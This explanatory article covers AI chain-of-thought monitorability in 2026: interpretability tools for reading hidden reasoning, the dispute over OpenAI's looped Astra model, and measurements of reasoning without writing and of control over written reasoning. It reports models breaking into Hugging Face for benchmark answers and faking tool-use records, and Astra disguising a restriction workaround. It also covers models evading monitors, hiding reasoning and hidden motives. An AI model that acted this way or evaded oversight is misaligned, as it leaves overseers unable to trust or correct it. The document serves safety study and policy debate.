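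DiffusionGemma's good monitorability results also don't show whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour such as cheating, because the only publicly available test of this produced no misbehaviour. The comparison with Gemma 4 therefore covers only whether a monitor can tell why a model changed its answer or which method it used. Engels and colleagues admit that their case for calling the vectors readable "is not airtight" and that a monitor would need much longer prompts to check every draft.

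### Translating hidden states into sentences

A list of likely tokens can reveal an intermediate number, but it is a poor way to express something like "the user seems to be testing me". In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the same language model:

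1. The first copy, which never changes, reads some text. The researchers record its hidden state at one token, usually about two thirds of the way up the layers.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives that vector in place of a token and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector.
4. Training compares the rebuilt vector with the original and adjusts the second and third copies to bring the two closer.

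The reconstructor learns directly from its error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. If *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average of all the vectors, the quality of the system is

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the description is no more useful than knowing the average vector, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

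A description can score well without being true, or even being in English. In some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. The descriptions therefore sound like plausible accounts of a model's thinking partly because they imitate accounts that Claude made up. To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the team reworded them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

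Independent evidence has confirmed some of the descriptions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found English prompts paired with untranslated foreign answers. In another test, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

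Safety researchers are most interested in what a model doesn't write down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and on less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never wrote that it suspected one. Nobody can check these figures against what the model represented internally, but they rose and fell as expected when the researchers made the tests more realistic or altered the model's internal signals about being tested.

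The same method missed some suspicions that Claude had written out. In a test that gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, Claude's suspicion that it was being tested appeared less often in the descriptions than in its own text. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right beside where Claude had written it.

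In a separate exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an AI auditor to discover it. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as made-up quotations from a text. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. Further training didn't lower the rate of false claims. Researchers can check a quotation against the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model intends in the same way.

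### Words a model is ready to say

Two months later, Anthropic researchers published a cheaper kind of reading in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer *ℓ*, they calculate how a small change in the hidden state there would affect the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, and average the result over a thousand texts:

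$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a hidden state by this table of numbers gives an approximate final state, which the model's usual last step turns into a ranked list of tokens. The direct conversion that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used assumes that every layer represents information as the last one does. This works for Coconut's thoughts, which come from the last layer, but often produces nonsense in earlier layers. The J-lens corrects for the difference between layers, although its readings remain mostly unintelligible in the first third of them.

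When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which the model never wrote. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could lead to harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

The researchers also suppressed everything the lens can detect. The model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is some of the best evidence that a model trained on human language also relies on concepts linked to words when it reasons silently. But the lens misses most of what a model represents, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, released an improved version of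 the lens in October 2026.

### A substitute for written reasoning?

Engels and colleagues hope that natural language autoencoders and similar tools will translate latent reasoning if simpler methods stop working. OpenAI staff also pointed to other ways of monitoring models when they defended Astra in September 2026. Sheffield and colleagues consider the DiffusionGemma research worthwhile but think such tools are unlikely to fully replace written reasoning, and they predict that the tools will become less effective as models grow.

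They give no experiment to support the prediction about size, and the existing evidence is mixed. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of Coconut's solutions they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points, while CODI's share changed by no more than eight points. Anthropic's reconstructions were worse for Opus 4.6 than for two smaller Claude models, but the descriptions of Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests of whether they contained useful information.

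A bigger problem is that the most capable tools and the models that reason in vectors have hardly met:

| What researchers read | Models | Tasks | Does reasoning continue in vectors between steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts | Coconut and CODI, up to 4 billion parameters | School math and short factual or common-sense questions | Yes, for six thoughts |
| Vectors passed between drafts | DiffusionGemma, 26 billion parameters | Coding, math, science and chat | Yes, in mixtures of known tokens |
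| Descriptions from autoencoders | Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Safety tests and audits | No, Claude writes its steps |
| J-lens word lists | Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 | Safety tests and short puzzles | No, Claude writes its steps |

The good results in the first two rows come from models whose training or design kept their vectors close to words. None of these studies tested a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through thousands of hidden steps, the case that made people worry about Coconut.

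Even a perfect description would differ from a chain of thought, because an ordinary transformer depends on what it writes but never reads the description that an autoencoder produces. A false or incomplete description therefore doesn't hurt its performance. Forcing a model to pass its hidden states through such descriptions wouldn't solve this, because Sheffield and colleagues' ban on codes rules out that workaround. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise expect that their own method would eventually produce a code if trained hard enough.

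The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing a chain of 1,000 continuous thoughts would take around 500,000 tokens. A developer that adopted latent reasoning to save tokens would use many times more than it saved if it wanted to read everything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. The J-lens needs much less computation but gives only lists of words.

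For now, these tools are better suited to investigating a suspicious case than to watching everything a model does. Engels and colleagues suggested a more demanding trial, in which researchers would train DiffusionGemma to plan strategically while it revises a draft and to keep the plan out of its final answer. Since the researchers would know what was hidden, they could check whether their tools detected it.

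## OpenAI's Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth, September 2026

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, the model it was about to release. Small looped models had existed for years, but nobody outside the companies knew of a looped frontier model.

According to an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, running some layers several times per token had improved Astra's performance, but it would also make Astra and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The article added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem for Astra, and that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried about developers who might take it further.

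Safety researchers were already nervous. In July, several of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a benchmark test. Outside investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought.

### From the leak to the release

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had worked on that investigation, wrote that the news about Astra, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He pointed out that the models in July had faked some records of their own tool use. He argued that if they had been able to reason at length out of sight, they could have hidden real commands among the fake ones and built a false story that nobody could detect from the text.

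Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI safety standards nonprofit, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the design "potentially reckless" in an interview for *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026). He noted that OpenAI was investing heavily in reading chains of thought in real time to prevent another incident like July's, and said that moving away from readable reasoning would be the wrong direction.

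Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story broke, saying he didn't want confused reporting to set off "a race into unmonitorability". He wrote that the computation graphs of Astra and OpenAI's other current frontier models had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

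Pachocki's reply calmed some critics. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a long review of the episode, collects many of the reactions. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, had first written that the news was very bad if true and that events were moving faster than in the scenario. After the reply, he called it "great news" that the increase in depth seemed minor, though he still wanted companies to go no further until they had much better safety tools. Kokotajlo, who runs the same group, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but found the direction worrying.

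OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that models of Astra's class could evade monitors of their chains of thought when researchers told them to try. So Astra was harder to monitor, as the leak had suggested, but OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater intelligence and not to its architecture. News coverage didn't always make this distinction. In *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, Chivers (2026) wrote on the news site Semafor that Astra "does more thinking beyond human oversight" and went straight on to explain neuralese.

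### What OpenAI did and did not confirm

Journalists differed on whether OpenAI had admitted to using loops. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed The Information's account. Hashim noticed that Pachocki hadn't denied that OpenAI used recurrence, and when he asked the company for more detail, it referred him back to Pachocki's post. Kahn understood Pachocki and his colleagues to mean that OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, declined to confirm or deny anything about the report.

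Korbak, who had helped lead the 2025 position paper and now worked at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trained a recurrent model at full scale would be one of the darkest in AI, and that "this day is not today". That would be a denial if a looped transformer counts as recurrent, but Korbak may have meant only models that pass hidden states from one token to the next, since many researchers use the word that way. Raschka thought the journalist might have misunderstood the technique or been describing a different one.

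| Claim about Astra | Who made it |
|---|---|
| It runs some of its layers several times per token | An anonymous source, through The Information |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, without publishing the figures |
| It writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models | OpenAI |
| OpenAI didn't intend this, and changes of architecture didn't cause it | OpenAI |
| It uses three or four loops | Arike, as a guess |

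These statements are best explained if Astra repeats some layers a few times and OpenAI's staff don't think this deserves the name neuralese, but that is an inference. According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more details of the architecture. In his reply, Pachocki had promised only to explain why monitoring was getting harder, and he did so on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*. He attributed this to more complicated training environments, models' growing control over their own reasoning, and their growing ability to do without it. The essay doesn't describe Astra's architecture or repeat the comparison with GPT-4.

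### A few loops or a long hidden chain

Kahn's article correctly describes looping as a block of layers feeding its output back to itself without producing text. But it also says that the final answer is the model's only text, which describes a model that does all its reasoning in hidden states, and Astra still writes a chain of thought. In an ordinary looped transformer, the loops end when the model produces a token, and the model doesn't feed the resulting hidden state back into the first layer for the next token.

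Suppose a task takes 600 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and a model can do six of them in one pass. It has to write down intermediate results about 100 times. If it runs its whole stack twice per token and gets twice as much done, it still has to write them down about 50 times, but a monitor would have less to read. With 100 latent steps in Coconut's style, it could do the entire task before writing a word, and a monitor would see only the answer.

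In *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, posted the day after the leak, Arike concluded that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary model with 64 layers. It might be slightly easier, because using the same weights twice limits what the model can compute. One researcher thought people were overreacting but would worry more if Astra did about 100 forward passes' worth of computing before each token, which seemed unlikely because such models are hard to train.

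Loops do make it easier to add depth later. A developer can't add layers to a finished ordinary transformer, so making it deeper means training a new model, which is slower and more expensive. A looped model can be trained mostly with a few loops and then run with more. Huginn worked with 64 loops although its training rarely went that high. Arike therefore thought it much more likely that someone would build a looped model with a depth of 10,000 operations than an ordinary one that deep.

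The commercial reason for using a few loops is fairly clear, but Kahn's account is questionable. He reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but Ouro's loops saved memory and little or no computation. Arike's post mentions a study in which running a block twice helped about as much as giving the model 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion.

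### Testing "within a factor of two of GPT-4"

OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so Pachocki gave a ratio to an unknown quantity. If GPT-4 has *L* layers and Astra runs a stack of *M* layers *r* times, counting depth in layers turns the statement into

$$rM \le 2L$$

Astra could loop twice if it has as many layers as GPT-4, or four times if it has half as many. Arike's guess of three or four loops assumes that Astra has somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4, but at least half as many. The number of loops could be higher if OpenAI repeats only part of the stack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-4 has 100 layers and Astra has 80, with 20 of them in the loop. Astra could then run the loop seven times and pass through 60 + 7 × 20 = 200 layers, just inside the limit.

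A doubling since GPT-4 wouldn't be out of line with the past. By the estimate of Sheffield and colleagues, the depth of language models grows by about 22% a year if computing power for training grows fivefold. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half years before Astra, and

$$1.22^{3.5} \approx 2.0$$

If GPT-4 was typical for its time, Astra could therefore be at the top of Pachocki's range and still be about as deep as expected for a large new model without loops.

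But twice the depth can allow much more than twice the hidden reasoning. Arike cites research on the no-CoT time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that a model solves half the time without writing. In open-weight models, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of that horizon. If the pattern held, a model with twice as many layers would have a horizon longer by a factor of

$$2^{\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

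Arike had little confidence in the exact figure because the models differed in other ways, and he expected repeated layers to help less than new ones.

Experts on circuit complexity had told Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, that a limit on depth has to be very low to guarantee much. A limit in the hundreds, which Arike took to mean layers, would be "a fake bound". The prediction market's limit of 100,000 operations was far looser, since GPT-3 could have looped about 250 times without exceeding it.

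The phrase "depth of the computation graph" is more seriously ambiguous, because it could refer to one token or to a whole answer. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, pointed out that the difference is enormous if the loops share stored attention data, as Huginn's can. Suppose a model loops ten times per token but has room to store data for only five loops. The sixth loop overwrites what the first one stored, so the first loop at the next token reads the sixth loop's result. No token gets more than ten loops, but the chain of hidden computation can extend through the whole text.

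Baert looked for signs of this by giving OpenAI's models long chains of small calculations with written reasoning switched off. A typical problem sets four variables, then changes them line by line ("b = b − d", "d = a + 1"), and the model has to give one final value. At a 50% success rate, Astra solved chains about four times as long as those solved by GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best of OpenAI's models, and seven times as long as those solved by GPT-4.

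Doubling a model's depth should at most double the longest strictly sequential chain it can complete, if each step takes as many layers as before. But Astra may use its layers better. Baert found that on some long, simple problems it could predict the result without doing every step, so he wrote two new versions that block the most obvious shortcuts. Every model's score fell, and Astra's lead over the others shrank to about a factor of three. One of the new versions uses only swaps, which a model can combine in pairs much as Mamba combines its updates, so even a long chain of them doesn't prove great depth. A reader also objected that OpenAI's statements would be close to outright lies if Astra shared attention data in this way.

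The experiment is good evidence for Baert's more modest conclusion, that depth is a poor guide to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out. It doesn't show that Pachocki's figure was false or that Astra has a hidden channel. OpenAI could settle that by saying whether the figure covers a whole answer.

If it does, the figure is fairly reassuring about this one model. After the July attack, Arike had come to think that a model would need less hidden reasoning to escape oversight than he had assumed, because it only has to find a way to fake its tool calls and can then use the fakes to think unobserved. He still doubted that twice GPT-4's depth was enough to do that reliably, though he thought 10 or 20 times might be. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests.

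### The argument from precedent

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were mainly worried that OpenAI had made the technique respectable, and that other companies would copy it and add more loops until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all. They were less worried about Astra's own reasoning. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might".

Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI had left room to increase Astra's recurrent depth. Pachocki's statement was consistent with a "dial" that the company had set low but could turn up at any time, perhaps after a little extra training. Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's ability to reason without writing had risen faster than the trend, and whether the design made it natural to increase the depth greatly in the next model. He said he would be much less concerned if more loops brought little benefit. The public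 evidence gives that possibility some support, since the largest looped models use the fewest loops, but none of those models is close to Astra's size.

Some people thought OpenAI should not have taken even a small step. Hashim explains their view by comparing such a step to crossing the Rubicon, because a norm against trading monitorability for performance is easiest to defend while nobody has broken it. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* (2026) develops the argument. In an ordinary reasoning model, only text returns from the top of the stack to the bottom. A categorical rule would forbid any other kind of recurrence, while a threshold rule would permit it up to some number of steps between readable tokens. OpenAI's defence of Astra assumes a threshold rule. The post argues that no company could be caught breaking such a rule, because nobody had agreed on the number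 and outsiders don't know how many layers the leading models have.

The post's main analogy is with nuclear weapons. The smallest nuclear bombs are less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so a ban on nuclear weapons makes little sense as a limit on explosive power. The ban works because it gives everyone an obvious place to stop, which a limit on yield would not do.

A categorical rule would have the awkward consequence of forbidding a 32-layer model looped twice while allowing a 64-layer model that is just as hard to monitor. The post accepts this, arguing that companies would be unlikely to agree to a limit on layers and that extra layers are hard enough to add that such a limit would achieve little. I think this is the strongest part of the case for a categorical rule, because it doesn't depend on Astra being dangerous.

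Adler's "redline" was at most informal. The 2025 position paper, which Pachocki had signed, asked companies only to measure monitorability and take it into account. *What is neuralese?* (2026), written within a day of the leak, describes a subtler worry among safety and policy researchers that a company could take a series of steps that each seem reasonable and stay within the letter of its commitments, but together remove every important safeguard.

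Pachocki feared a different precedent, in which rivals would abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believed OpenAI already had. His colleague Micah Carroll said that a race to the bottom caused by a false belief would be "incredibly stupid". *What is neuralese?* replies that staff at the leading companies already know about these designs, while journalists, legislators and the public need to hear about them before they can respond. The people building such a model also bear far more responsibility for a race than the people discussing it.

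Carroll expected companies to have reasons of their own to stop, since nobody wants a very capable model that can do serious harm without anyone noticing. *Astra is hard to monitor* is less optimistic. It argues that a company that keeps its models readable takes the whole loss in performance, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else, so each company will tend to preserve too little readability.

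### Achiam's case against relying on written reasoning

Achiam rejected the premise that companies should treat legible reasoning as a principle. He admired the work done to protect it and thought that work had been worthwhile. But he considered written reasoning too fragile to be the backstop for long-term safety, and said that strategies built on it were "definitely doomed". He thought efforts to understand models should go far beyond reading their written reasoning.

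Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early if it is useful in the meantime and nothing can replace it. Achiam replied that he objected to using the technique as a foundation at all, and that coordinating everyone around something so brittle was about the worst strategy he could imagine. Shavit pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far people can rely on written reasoning.

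Achiam and Shavit were partly arguing about different periods, so Achiam could be right about the long term and Shavit about the next few years. In his essay, Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" but reports that it is weakening. The practical disagreement is about how soon a substitute for it will arrive. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, predicted that within a year tools for reading a model's internals would be at least as good as monitoring its text in every respect. Greenblatt thought this could happen in a year only if the text lost almost all its value for monitoring. The state of the tools in 2026 supports Greenblatt's view, since researchers had barely tried the best of them on models that reason in vectors.

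### Where other developers stood

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the idea that interpretability would make up for the loss of readable reasoning "total bullshit", and described written reasoning as the best current tool for safety. He wasn't very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he was worried about a gradual slide towards a large number of loops. He was giving his own opinion, not Google's.

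Anthropic had a reason to oppose a race, because part of a safety argument it made in February relied on its model's limited ability to reason opaquely. But outsiders knew little about its models' designs. One reader of Arike's post asked what had happened to the speculation from that spring that Anthropic's Mythos was also a looped transformer.

Chinese developers showed their position mainly through what they built. Raschka compared the reports about Astra with Nanbeige 4.2, a Chinese model that openly repeats its layers, and in October ByteDance followed with Recycler, which passes hidden states from token to token. At the time of the Astra leak, The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers* presented the change as an industry trend. ByteDance had helped develop Ouro almost a year before Astra, and these events don't show that other developers were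 following OpenAI's example. But an agreement among American companies would leave out some of the developers most active in this research.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

On 10 September, Redwood Research set out what companies could disclose so that outsiders wouldn't have to argue from leaks and social media posts. It asked for regular reports on architecture, regular evidence about monitorability, and a published policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning.

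The reports on architecture would give the approximate spread of opaque serial depth across a company's models. They would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Redwood wanted prototypes included because a company can abandon an unsafe design more easily at that stage, and because public understanding would otherwise lag behind the research. The company would publish its method and also apply it to open-weight models so people could compare the results.

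An outside organisation would verify the figures without needing to see the designs. It could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. Companies would also say whether their agents send each other vectors or store shared memories as vectors, since a depth score can miss this.

Redwood suggested another measurement that comes closer to what critics wanted to know about Astra. A company would test how well its models perform without written reasoning and compare this with their overall ability. The two normally rise together as models improve. If a new architecture raised performance without written reasoning much faster than past experience would predict, it would probably be enabling more hidden reasoning, whatever its depth.

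To gather evidence on monitorability, Redwood proposed giving a model an ordinary task and a secret act of sabotage, and checking whether it could finish both without a monitor catching it. Researchers would begin by telling the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Training matters because the model might otherwise underperform on purpose. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months.

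In the policy, the company would explain which designs it considers risky, what evidence would convince it that one is safe, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood also wanted to know roughly how many researchers and how much computing power each company devotes to such designs, which would give people warning before a model appeared.

A depth score alone wouldn't answer Greenblatt's question about the dial, because it only describes a model at the settings people use. Redwood also asks for enough information to judge whether an architecture could support much more hidden reasoning, which would answer it. The proposal is voluntary and sets no maximum depth. Under it, the public would learn how far each company had gone, but no company would be required to stop.

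### European reporting and calls for regulation

OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, so it already had to file a report on Astra with the AI Office. The model came out a month after the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules underlying the code. TNW observed that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the code such a report has an official recipient.

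The two requests differ because the position paper called on developers to publish their results, whereas a filing with a regulator doesn't by itself give other researchers any information. The AI Office would still be well placed to ask whether Pachocki's figure covered one token or a whole answer, and how many loops Astra can run.

In the United States, proposals ranged from audits to protest. *What is neuralese?* calls for "regulations with teeth", encourages public protest, and suggests that employees of companies building such models push for reform or quit. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had joined OpenAI, thought the panic rested on a false claim. But he wrote that people were judging complicated technical questions with almost no facts, as if investors had to work out a company's accounts by arguing online. He also wanted legislation, to establish independent audits and leave experts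 free to tell the government and the public what they found. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, agreed, but added that until such audits exist, public alarm is the only check available.

Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead the work on an industry-wide standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about "potential concrete standards", according to Axios. In Astra's system card, the company said it would not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned, but it didn't name the limit.

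Pachocki went further in his essay three days after the release. He wanted governments to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into widely mandated requirements for continued development that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

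## Why written reasoning is revealing less, 2026

Models have been getting better at answering hard questions without writing out their reasoning since at least 2019, long before anyone reported repeated layers in a leading company's model. Critics of Astra feared that repeated layers would let models reason without showing it. Astra's design may have added to the older trend, but OpenAI and outside researchers disagree about how much.

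### Questions that take people three minutes

Ward, Gould and colleagues measured the trend in a June 2026 paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning. Prompts and limits on the output format kept the models from writing out reasoning before they answered.

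The researchers then compared each model's success rate with the time a person would need for the same question, with a calculator, pencil and paper but no AI. Some benchmarks came with timing data, and for others the team ran small trials. For the rest they relied on estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, which had seen examples of real human times. The curve they fitted for each model can be written as

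$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time, *p* is the model's chance of success and β controls how steeply that chance falls as questions get longer. When *t* equals *T*, the chance is exactly one half, so *T* is the model's no-CoT time horizon. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of three minutes would solve 75% of one-minute questions and 9% of half-hour ones.

Human times are uncertain, so the team also measured difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed for each question. o3-mini made eight attempts, and its shortest successful one set the figure. The two measures gave similar trends:

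| | In human time | In o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 373 days (167–691) | 437 days (341–571) |
| Forecast for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Forecast for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The interval for human time is wide, but even its slow end gives almost ten minutes by 2030. The trend stayed roughly the same when the team left out any single model or used only questions with measured human times. It is also much slower than the trend METR had found for software tasks done with written reasoning, where the horizon doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from reasoning in text.

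Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a long-term plan, such as colluding with other copies of itself. They measured what models could do without writing, but some models write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. The figures may be too low, since reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and may be bad at it.

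### Astra and the half-hour problem

Three months later, the published result for one new model was already above the forecast for 2030. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models. On competition mathematics, AISI put Astra's no-CoT horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the rate Ward and colleagues found, an increase of that size should take

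$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{30.9}{3.6}\right) \times 373 \approx 3.1 \times 373 \approx 1{,}160 \text{ days}$$

or a little over three years. The comparison is rough because AISI tested only mathematics. But the fastest doubling time Ward and colleagues found for any single subject was 246 days, and at that rate the increase would still take two years.

AISI warned that Astra's figure might be inflated because some of the problems could have appeared in its training data, allowing it to remember answers instead of working them out. This probably doesn't explain the whole jump. Astra had a clear lead on the chains of small calculations that Baert made up himself, which it is unlikely to have seen before. OpenAI's tests also showed that Astra could do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off, including on tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so couldn't write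 out its working anywhere else.

AISI's later figures give a gap of nearly sevenfold instead of almost ninefold, which is still far above the trend. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute reported in December that Astra could solve problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while no earlier model it had tested managed problems that take them more than about six.

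### Shorter and emptier chains of thought

A model that can do more without writing may simply write less, and this accounts for most of what OpenAI found when it measured Astra's monitorability. The company used the evaluations that OpenAI had introduced in December 2025, plus three newer ones, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of innocent cases cleared}$$

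A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72, but one that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the innocent cases.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Astra's chains were often short, and more of them were empty or nearly empty than Sol's, so they left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap was especially large when both models ran at medium reasoning effort, because Astra then wrote much less than Sol.

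In several of the tests, the gap mostly closed once OpenAI compared long chains of similar length. This fits nostalgebraist's 2025 argument that a more capable model will still write out its reasoning on problems that are hard enough. It also means how much hidden reasoning there is to worry about depends on the task. A harmful act that needs hours of work should still show up in the written reasoning, but the range of harmful acts a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning is growing with the time horizon.

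Length only partly explains why written reasoning reveals less. On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, gave what looked like an independent justification. In another test, Astra got around a restriction on a coding task and described the workaround as ordinary modularization. GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the restriction. OpenAI found Astra's wording more ambiguous and consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

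A monitor that could see only actions and answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this improvement was real, because Astra's answers more often mentioned information that had influenced them. In other tests, OpenAI traced the difference to mistakes by the monitor. A monitor that could see the reasoning as well generally did worse with Astra than with its predecessor.

AISI added that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases, although people could usually follow it. AISI also had some preliminary evidence that the text got harder to read later in tasks with many steps. It didn't directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

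### Following instructions about the reasoning itself

Written reasoning can also become less trustworthy if a model learns to control what appears in it. Researchers call this ability CoT controllability. A model that can keep a word out of its reasoning when a user asks might also be able to leave out a plan without being asked.

OpenAI measures controllability with more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to avoid certain words, use only lowercase letters or add a particular word to the end of every sentence. Longer chains are harder to control, so the company compared chains of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models followed the instruction at these rates:

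| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models had to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters while they solved a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the strange instruction, then broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of sentences. Astra worked through the problem in alternating case from the first word. All three got the right answer.

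In a separate test with different tasks, AISI found that Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Their control still weakened as the reasoning got longer. Phoenix Technology reported that, by December, even the newest models AISI had tested struggled to sustain that control for tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI hadn't expected Astra's control over its reasoning to rise during reinforcement learning. In March 2026, the company had reported that larger models had slightly more control over their reasoning, but that this control fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. That was reassuring, because companies were increasing both. OpenAI said it was still investigating why Astra was different.

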